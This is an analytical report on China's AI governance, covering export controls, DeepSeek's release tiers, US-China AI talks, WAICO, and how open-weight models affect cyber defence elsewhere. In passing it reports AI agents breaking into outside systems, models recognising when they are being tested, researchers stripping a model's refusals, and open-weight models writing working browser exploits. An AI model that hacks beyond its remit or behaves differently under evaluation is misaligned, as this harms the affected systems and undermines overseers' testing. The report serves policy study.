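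The comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later Akin still described the scope of both the controls and registration as unsettled, and no final catalogue appears to have come out by early December. The automatic licences are not in force either. For now, companies must register without knowing how the promised exceptions will work.

### Asset protection, safety or a warning?

The ministries wrote special provisions for open-source exports and publicly promised to make them easy, so the least convincing interpretation of the announcement is the one some foreign developers feared, that it would end China's open releases. The title of Concordia AI's brief on the subject includes the words "not the end of open weight". Companies have also kept publishing. Tencent released Hy4's weights five weeks after registration began.

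Colville thinks the aim is more to monitor releases than to obstruct them. The early registration supports his view. ChinaTalk found no precedent for early registration in previous revisions of the catalogue, and believes Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

The burden on companies will depend on the waiting time. China has used automatic licences for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A company that spends months preparing a model could tolerate that wait, but it would find it harder to cope if the ministry delayed licences when it suited the government. In 2025 the same ministry disrupted the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, by processing ordinary export licences slowly.

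Protecting intellectual property explains more of the list. Besides models, the list covers gene therapies and solar technology, in which Chinese companies are also strong. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 describes a shift from fearing foreign restrictions to guarding the family assets. The rule on foreign control also fits this explanation. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had to use a security review to undo the deal. Under the new rules it could instead refuse a licence.

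This interpretation also explains the exception for APIs, since a customer who rents access never receives the weights. It fits less well with automatic licences for open-source releases, which would let a company give its weights to anyone more easily than it could sell them to one foreign customer. The ministries probably accept the loss of published weights and want to keep unpublished know-how and the companies themselves under Chinese control.

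The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the export controls. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code, and said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ban on exporting such AI is a real security measure, as is the ban in the list's biomedical section on exporting methods that make pathogens more dangerous.

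The thresholds for large models are harder to defend on these grounds, because a model's size is a poor measure of the damage it could do to a hospital's network. As the ministry describes them, automatic licences don't require a company to test its model for dangerous abilities first. Dangerous technology also becomes exempt once it is public, although this is partly because nobody can take it back.

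The controls on hacking and pathogens therefore seem to be mainly about security, while those on large models seem mainly to protect valuable technology and let officials see what is leaving the country. Thorbecke adds in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could stop the flow of models. Even if nobody intended this as a threat, foreign companies that depend on the next Qwen or Kimi model now have a reason to care about their government's relations with China. The ministry has already promised easier exports for some cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

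### DeepSeek sets its own limit

A company may decide to withhold a leading model's weights before the government does. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The company still supports open weights, but approval to offer a model online will no longer mean approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The table follows IT Home's account of the three levels.

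| Level | The model's ability | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | No special conditions |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis of red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis of red lines, and documented evidence of an adequate safety margin; otherwise the weights stay private |

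DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that an otherwise mediocre model can therefore reach L3 if it is unusually good at hacking. Testing without guardrails also makes sense, since a downloaded copy may have none.

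Like Moonshot's limit on hacking ability, the policy has the weakness that it depends on what others have released. If Moonshot publishes a dangerous model, a slightly less dangerous one from DeepSeek falls into L1 and needs no analysis of red lines. Each such release adds little danger on its own, as DeepSeek could point out, but a series of companies following the same rule could publish steadily more dangerous models with little scrutiny of most of them.

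DeepSeek would also judge its own safety margin, and it has not yet withheld any model under the policy. Still, the policy is a change for DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors a few months earlier that even its strongest models would be open. The Russian newspaper AiF contrasts that promise with the new policy in *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026).

The policy should have little effect on DeepSeek's releases while the company stays well behind the Americans, since most of its models would be in L1 or L2. But as it gets closer to the frontier, it will more often have to prove that a model is safe enough to publish.

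## What have China's talks with the United States and its international proposals produced?

By early December 2026, China's talks with the United States had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a promise to set up a channel for AI incidents, and an understanding on military AI that only the American side has described. China has also founded an international organisation with 29 members, but none of these results limits what a company may train or release.

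### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The Biden administration had to press for the first talks. A member of its team recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. Beijing agreed to talk when it realised that other countries expected the two leading AI powers to act, and that it had little to lose.

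In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to China-US Focus, the two sides agreed to discuss areas of concern and explain how each country handles AI risks at home, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese view of the meeting in its title, but also cites Chinese experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

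The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress because the two sides came to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* gives a more favorable account of the Geneva meeting, crediting it with Biden and Xi's statement six months later, in November 2024, that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They might have agreed on this without the Geneva meeting, but the statement is the clearest limit on AI that both governments have publicly accepted.

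The statement covers only the final decision to launch. It doesn't restrict AI systems that warn of incoming missiles, which a president may rely on when making that decision. It also gives neither country a way to check whether the other is complying. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines for its use there and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

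### A second start, through the trade talks

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety altogether, according to ChinaTalk. But in the autumn of 2025, Xi told Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, AI Safety in China reported. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue.

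China and the United States have given different accounts of each of their three meetings in 2026. The table uses Domino Theory for May, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) for September and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) for November.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" will keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue will help AI to serve human civilisation and the common welfare |
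| Washington, September | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which will next meet "by November", and agreed to set up a channel for incidents | The two countries agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, which will next meet "in November", and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

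The September accounts are nearly identical, probably because officials had negotiated the text. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". In May and November, each government gave its own account, and those accounts differ much more.

The American aim in May of keeping powerful models from non-state actors would mean restricting the weights that Chinese companies publish. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that week against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. She supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept risk assessments that the United States had defined alone.

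Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. According to CCTV News, China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade mechanism.

The arrangement gives AI a place in regular talks led by people with direct access to both presidents. But neither Bessent nor He is a specialist in AI safety, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. The foreign ministry seems to have a smaller role. A journalist asked its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, on 8 October when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred him to the responsible department,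 according to Beijing Daily.

At the Washington summit, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said he would rather not share technology while his country was ahead. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

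### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The promised channel is the most practical result of the September summit. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on why it might be needed. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into outside systems, including an Australian government site. LaRoche wrote that if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure the same way, it is unclear how Washington could assure Beijing that this was not an attack.

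Suppose the agents enter the control network of a Chinese power company. Its engineers see an intrusion from American servers. Washington can warn Beijing only if the American developer has noticed that its agents are missing and told the government. The warning must then reach a Chinese official who understands it and can contact the power company. Beijing might still doubt the warning, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The developer's records of the agents' actions would help show that the intrusion was an accident, but they might also reveal details of an unreleased model.

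None of this has been settled in public. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, published a more detailed list of open questions, carried in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments planned to discuss specifics in November because time had been very short in September. According to Yuyuan Tantian, they need to decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. They also need to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control.

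The last item on the reporting list would make the channel stronger than a hotline, because governments would have to call even when the news is embarrassing, not only when they want to. On 10 November, Bessent described something closer to a hotline, in which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

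After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation remained unclear. This agreement is weaker than the September promise to establish one. There is no public evidence that the channel is working yet or that either government has used it.

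### Did the November session take place?

The planned session of the China-US dialogue on AI probably did not take place, at least on the expected date. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), published by Taiwan's United Daily News on 21 November, said both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November. No other outlet appears to have given that date. Three days later, in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) was still proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

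By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen either.

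The two countries' farm trade group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. An AI session held three days later would probably have had a similar announcement, so the lack of one suggests that no session took place. But governments have more reason to keep quiet about dangerous AI than about farm goods, so a private meeting is possible. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

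### Human control and the speed of war

The evidence for the understanding on military AI is an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would allow a general to approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

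VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024 but much less documented.

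Beijing had reason to leave the military out of its account, because its diplomats' long-standing calls for restraint contrast with the army's plans. Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council in 2023 that countries must ensure "autonomous machine killing does not occur". But the People's Liberation Army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare (智能化, *zhinenghua*), in which AI helps to find targets, plan operations and direct weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

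Human control slows decisions that the army hopes to speed up. If an AI system proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, the officer has 36 seconds for each. The officer is formally involved in every decision but can do little more than accept the system's recommendation. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to start relying on such recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay with people. The American armed forces face the same temptation, and each side's preparations give the other a reason to go faster.

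A useful agreement would therefore have to specify what the human must do. For example, it could require an officer to examine the evidence for a target, or set a minimum time for certain decisions. A rival could hardly check compliance with either rule from outside, because a weapon that needs human approval to fire looks much like one that doesn't.

### From the United Nations to WAICO

China's international proposals began with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023. In it, China supported discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI and encouraged the use of AI to prevent AI risks. The following month, China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which states that many AI risks are international and best addressed through cooperation.

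In the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released on 26 July 2025, China renewed its call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" and promised to help developing countries access and use AI. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai a year later.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says all 29 founding members of WAICO belong to the Global South, a loose term for developing countries that here includes Russia. Other members include Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Senegal and Pakistan. A Chinese official said privately that Beijing hopes to expand the membership greatly, mostly with more Global South countries.

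So far, these plans are much better developed on access to AI than on safety. In his speech at the launch, Xi promised to help the Global South with skills and infrastructure, and China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through centres linked to the African Union, the South-East Asian group ASEAN and other forums. That is a modest number, since even if every place went to the African Union's 55 members, each country would get about 90.

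The chair's statement at the July conference called for keeping to a safety "bottom line" and for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists and criminal networks, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Nearly any government could accept these aims. Chatham House mentions no power for WAICO to inspect developers or test models, and no budget. As the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members, China will probably pay much of the cost and have corresponding influence.

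WAICO's membership also limits what it can do about dangerous models. The United States is not a member, so the organisation's rules could not bind the American companies that build the most capable models. China is the only founding member with several leading developers. WAICO could still help members that want to test imported models or report faults in them, since most of these members lack the specialists to do this alone.

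Chinese leaders still say the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. Xi has urged it to take a leading role, and Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in 2025 that countries should work out "robust rules" within its framework. The position is principled, since every country has a seat at the UN and AI will affect them all. It also suits Beijing, which has a veto in the Security Council and many partners in the General Assembly. Founding WAICO as a separate organisation based in Shanghai fits less easily with this preference for the UN. Tsinghua CISS notes that some in Washington regard WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on chip and AI supply chains.

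Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Such differences give China an opening with American allies. China and Australia agreed in November to set up a dialogue on the safety, governance and uses of AI, United Daily News reported.

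### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial meetings went on while the governments were not talking. The best known on catastrophic risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Most signatories of their statements are senior scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from Western universities, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua.

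In their statements, the signatories have asked for more than either government has offered. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek to increase its power unduly, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their models stay within such lines. They also called for research into how countries could verify each other's compliance.

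The effect of the scientists' statements on policy is hard to trace. Yao became a leading figure in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. TC260's 2026 framework covers deception and self-improvement, both on the Beijing list, but its drafters cited industry reports of recent incidents and might have added these risks without the scientists' statements. Policy differs most clearly from the scientists' statements on verification, which neither the nuclear statement nor the September agreement provides for.

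The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security centre have run an older series of talks on national security since October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, started the project. Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the participants agreed on the meaning of 25 terms but not on the difference between autonomy and intelligence. Officials would face the same difficulty in defining terms if they tried to write down what Bessent described in Shenzhen.

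Ideas from this group may be reaching officials. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, who leads the Chinese side, warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents, and four months later the presidents agreed to create one. Other people had the same idea, so the timing is some evidence of the group's influence but not proof. At a minimum, the unofficial meetings have left both countries with people who understand what the other side means by the words it uses.

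### Would China accept binding limits?

MIRI has made the most direct case that China might cooperate with other countries on governing AI. In an October 2026 memo, it argues that Beijing has long been willing to do so, citing statements by Xi, two other members of the leadership, diplomats and scientists. The range of speakers is impressive, and some of the statements are fairly specific, such as Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons and the 2023 Initiative's support for an international institution.

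China is willing to engage, but none of the statements in the memo commits it to a limit on training compute, a halt to self-improving systems or foreign inspection of its laboratories. The most alarming statements come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, who cannot commit the government. The memo also doesn't explain why China sent diplomats concerned about export controls to Geneva when the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks.

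McGuire takes the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before a Trump–Xi summit. He predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls, which he thinks could change Beijing's calculations. Chatham House puts more stress on influence, seeing WAICO as a way for China to win over the Global South and help set the world's rules. It also argues that "human control" in China effectively means control by Party bodies such as CAC.

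The pursuit of influence explains WAICO well but the talks with Washington less well, because a channel for reporting incidents would gain China little support in Africa and could force it to admit its own companies' failures. The wish for chips is not a full explanation either. Three days after Washington announced new chip controls, Beijing called for cooperation on AI safety in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, without mentioning chip controls. China had threatened countermeasures over the new controls, so it was apparently willing to keep the two subjects separate, at least in public.

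Trump rejects international regulation of AI, so China can call for global rules with little risk of being asked to sign strict ones. As long as that remains true, China's statements are weak evidence of what it would accept. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Chinese experts have been more specific about what they would support. Gong Ke, who directs a national institute for AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum in early December that China and the United States should agree on a definition of AI accidents and on which ones they must report. At the same event, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, rejected a general slowdown but said restrictions could target systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. A treaty with those restrictions would cover some of the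 same danger as the scientists' red line on self-improvement.

The evidence is strongest that China would accept narrow limits that apply equally to both countries. It has accepted one on nuclear weapons and has agreed in principle to exchange warnings. There is little evidence that it would accept a cap on the power of its models while they trail American ones, because a common cap that left the Americans ahead would make their lead permanent. A cap set above the level both countries had already reached might be easier to accept, but China would then have to let foreigners verify that its laboratories were staying below it. No Chinese official has publicly offered such verification, and the United States has not proposed it.

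## What does China's course mean for AI safety rules in other countries?

No agreement limits what American or Chinese companies may train or publish, so other governments' rules have to account for Chinese models as they are released. Those models are cheap, popular and a few months behind the American ones, and nobody can recall their weights after release. Some politicians see this as a reason for lighter safety rules at home, while others see it as a reason to keep Chinese models out of their countries.

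### The argument that China will not slow down

President Trump opposed a slowdown in September 2026 on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China, Qi reports. The argument needs four premises:

- A slowdown would cost American companies progress.
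- Chinese companies would carry on at their present pace.
- They would therefore catch up or take the lead.
- A Chinese lead would do more harm than the slowdown would prevent.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts the last premise but not Trump's conclusion. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he would slow AI development as far as the American lead allows, and protect that lead by denying China chips, chipmaking equipment and the use of data centres abroad.

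If American companies are seven months ahead and slow down while Chinese companies do not, the American lead lasts seven months divided by the fraction by which they slow down. In the last column of the table, Chinese companies also slow down, but half as much, because they have less to copy.

| American slowdown | Lead lasts, if China keeps its pace | Lead lasts, if China slows half as much |
|---|---|---|
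| 2 per cent | 29 years | 58 years |
| 25 per cent | 2.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 50 per cent | 14 months | 28 months |
| Complete halt | 7 months | 14 months |

Most actual proposals belong in the first row. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules being seriously proposed would slow American companies by 1 to 2 per cent, while they have a tenfold advantage over China in computing power. That is one blogger's estimate, but even if the true slowdown were five times larger, the lead would last almost six years. A rule that held back each new model for two months of testing would shorten the lead by two months in total, because the company could work on the next model during the testing.

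The argument is much stronger against a long halt by one country, but most people who want a halt want a mutual one. Pause AI, the most extreme group that Astral Codex Ten considers, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

The last column depends on how much Chinese companies copy. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain Kimi K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI might be expected to say the opposite. Chinese companies also learn from the leaders in other ways, so a slower American frontier would still hold them back somewhat. The effect would shrink as they caught up, because they would have less to learn from the leaders.

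Another reply is that Beijing has its own reasons for restraint. Uren expects Chinese regulators to rein in very capable open-weight models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. He wants Washington to help shape those rules. The export controls China proposed in October partly support his prediction. But they would limit exports, not training, so a Chinese company could still build the most dangerous model in the world if it kept the weights in China.

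The economist Haishi Li says in Pak (2026), *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that Washington's November rule on rented chips will slow Chinese AI companies but leave Chinese chipmakers with "the whole Chinese market". Paul Triolo thinks those chipmakers could start to meet demand from next year. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese rivals short of chips, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. If Li and Triolo are right, the controls protect that lead now but also help China build a chip industry that could end it.

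The premise that a Chinese lead would be disastrous gets the least scrutiny. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which abilities the leader would be ahead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh industry, alliances and energy, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. Hacking is the best example of how a lead could matter, because a country whose models find software flaws first can exploit or repair them first. In most other fields, the value of a few months' lead is unproven.

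Beijing could use the same argument about Washington, and each government's refusal would then justify the other's.

Most countries have no lead in AI to lose. A Brazilian rule on how hospitals may use AI, for example, would not slow down any laboratory in California or Hangzhou, so concern about losing a lead gives Brazil no reason to drop it. But Brazil still has an interest in the gap between American and Chinese models, because the gap helps it predict what criminals will soon be able to download.

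### How long defenders have

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models have four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so by that estimate open-weight models should have matched it between early August and early November.

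When the British institute tested Mythos Preview in April, the model completed a simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, averaged 17 in July, so it reached Opus 4.6's level on this test about five months later but was still short of Mythos.

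Zhipu's GLM-5.3 closed most of the remaining gap, at least in writing attack code. It came out in August, and by 10 September the company was publishing its weights. Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software that the British and American institutes had used for K3. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is small enough to be chance. Anthropic's researchers also weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities.

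On this test the window lasted about five months, within the British range. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In the same article, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep discussed Mythos's ability to write working attacks and said "nothing open-weight is close to that". His comment was about the summer, when GLM-5.2 was Zhipu's newest model.

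Anthropic has an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, and one benchmark is a narrow basis for comparison. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, combines many tests and places GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, just before Mythos. The evidence suggests that by late 2026 anyone could download a model roughly as good as Mythos Preview at writing attacks, and probably somewhat worse at long operations.

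By July, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of the network attack. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, open-weight models will match that by February 2027.

Few defenders get the whole window. The time they can use is

lag − wait for access to the closed model − time to repair the software.

A hospital software supplier that waited three months for access, then needed two more to fix its product and install the update, would have used up all five months. Some suppliers would have had no access at all. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July but Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. For a foreign company without access to a comparable closed model, GLM-5.3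 may have been the first such tool available, and criminals got it on the same day.

Another, much shorter window runs from when a software maker publishes a fix to when users install it. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version number of the Firefox browser and the public code changes made since then. The model worked out which changes fixed security flaws, then built attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in 12 to 48 hours each, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on it. Epoch advises getting fixes to users faster after publishing them, which software companies in any country could do without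 waiting for a decision in Beijing.

Working attack code doesn't necessarily cause widespread damage. Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) had argued in early October that little had changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of the month, after a run of serious software flaws that some called "Black October", he mostly stood by this but was nervous. An attacker with the Firefox exploit still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it. Lambert also says responders were strained but coping. The disclosures don't prove that open-weight models were responsible, since defenders were also using closed models to look for flaws.

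### Where the legal thresholds fall

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. Their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the largest Chinese model in ChinaTalk's October estimate, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, falls between them.

| Rule | Threshold | A model of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Twice the threshold, so presumed to pose "systemic risk" |
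| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A fifth of the threshold, so not covered |

Chinese developers achieve their results with less compute, so California exempts a model such as GLM-5.3 even though it nearly matched Mythos Preview on a dangerous task. The exemption may not last long. If the compute behind the largest Chinese models grows fivefold a year, they will reach California's compute threshold around October 2027. If it grows threefold, they will reach it about six months later. Even then, SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would cover Alibaba, whose revenue is far higher, but might not cover a start-up.

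The EU's lower threshold covers the Chinese model, but the duties are harder to enforce. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes uploading weights to a public repository. A developer in Beijing must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and appoint a representative in the EU. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules unless they pose systemic risk. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

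If Europeans have already downloaded a model's weights 50,000 times, the developer can still test the model, write the required documents and report incidents it hears about. But it cannot monitor those copies, add a filter to them or switch them off, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, which might remove it from Hugging Face but not from anyone's server, or fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine is a real threat to Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, but much less of one to a company with no European business.

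Europeans who use the model do not automatically take on the duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would mean running roughly 1,300 Nvidia H100s for 100 days. Almost no start-up does that, so if the Chinese developer ignores the law, probably nobody carries out the systemic-risk duties. A developer can shift the duties to a European company by clearly excluding the EU in its licence, because a European company that then builds a product on the model counts as the model's provider. The Act would be more effective if the EU got developers to comply before they published the weights.

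### Testing Chinese models, alone or together

Governments can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and the computing is cheap. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Building the simulated network and employing people who understand the results is expensive. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already do this, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers mathematics, software engineering and science as well as hacking. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recommends that Britain concentrate on such testing because a model's abilities matter more than its country of origin.

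Testing can help defenders prepare for a new model, but it does not stop the model's release. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and neither institute had the power to delay the release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested.

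Shared tests save money and are more persuasive. A ministry in Nairobi could use the K3 assessment without building its own network, but it would still have to check how the model behaves in Swahili. Partners in shared tests must also show each other attack methods they would rather keep secret. Tests run jointly with Chinese evaluators would be the most persuasive to both sides, but also the most sensitive to arrange. An exchange of testing methods, which Cai Cuihong supports and Scott Bessent expects, would be a smaller step.

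### Procurement limits and bans

A government can refuse to buy or use Chinese models for its own work. This keeps them away from classified files and sensitive systems, where a hijacked agent or hidden back door would do the most damage, and the government gives up little if there are good alternatives. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, American officials have considered procurement rules alongside sanctions and security warnings. Such measures can have effects well beyond government. Ball predicted a strategy of creating just enough legal uncertainty that "every regulated enterprise backs off". Banks and hospitals would then avoid Chinese models even though no one had shown that the models were unsafe for them.

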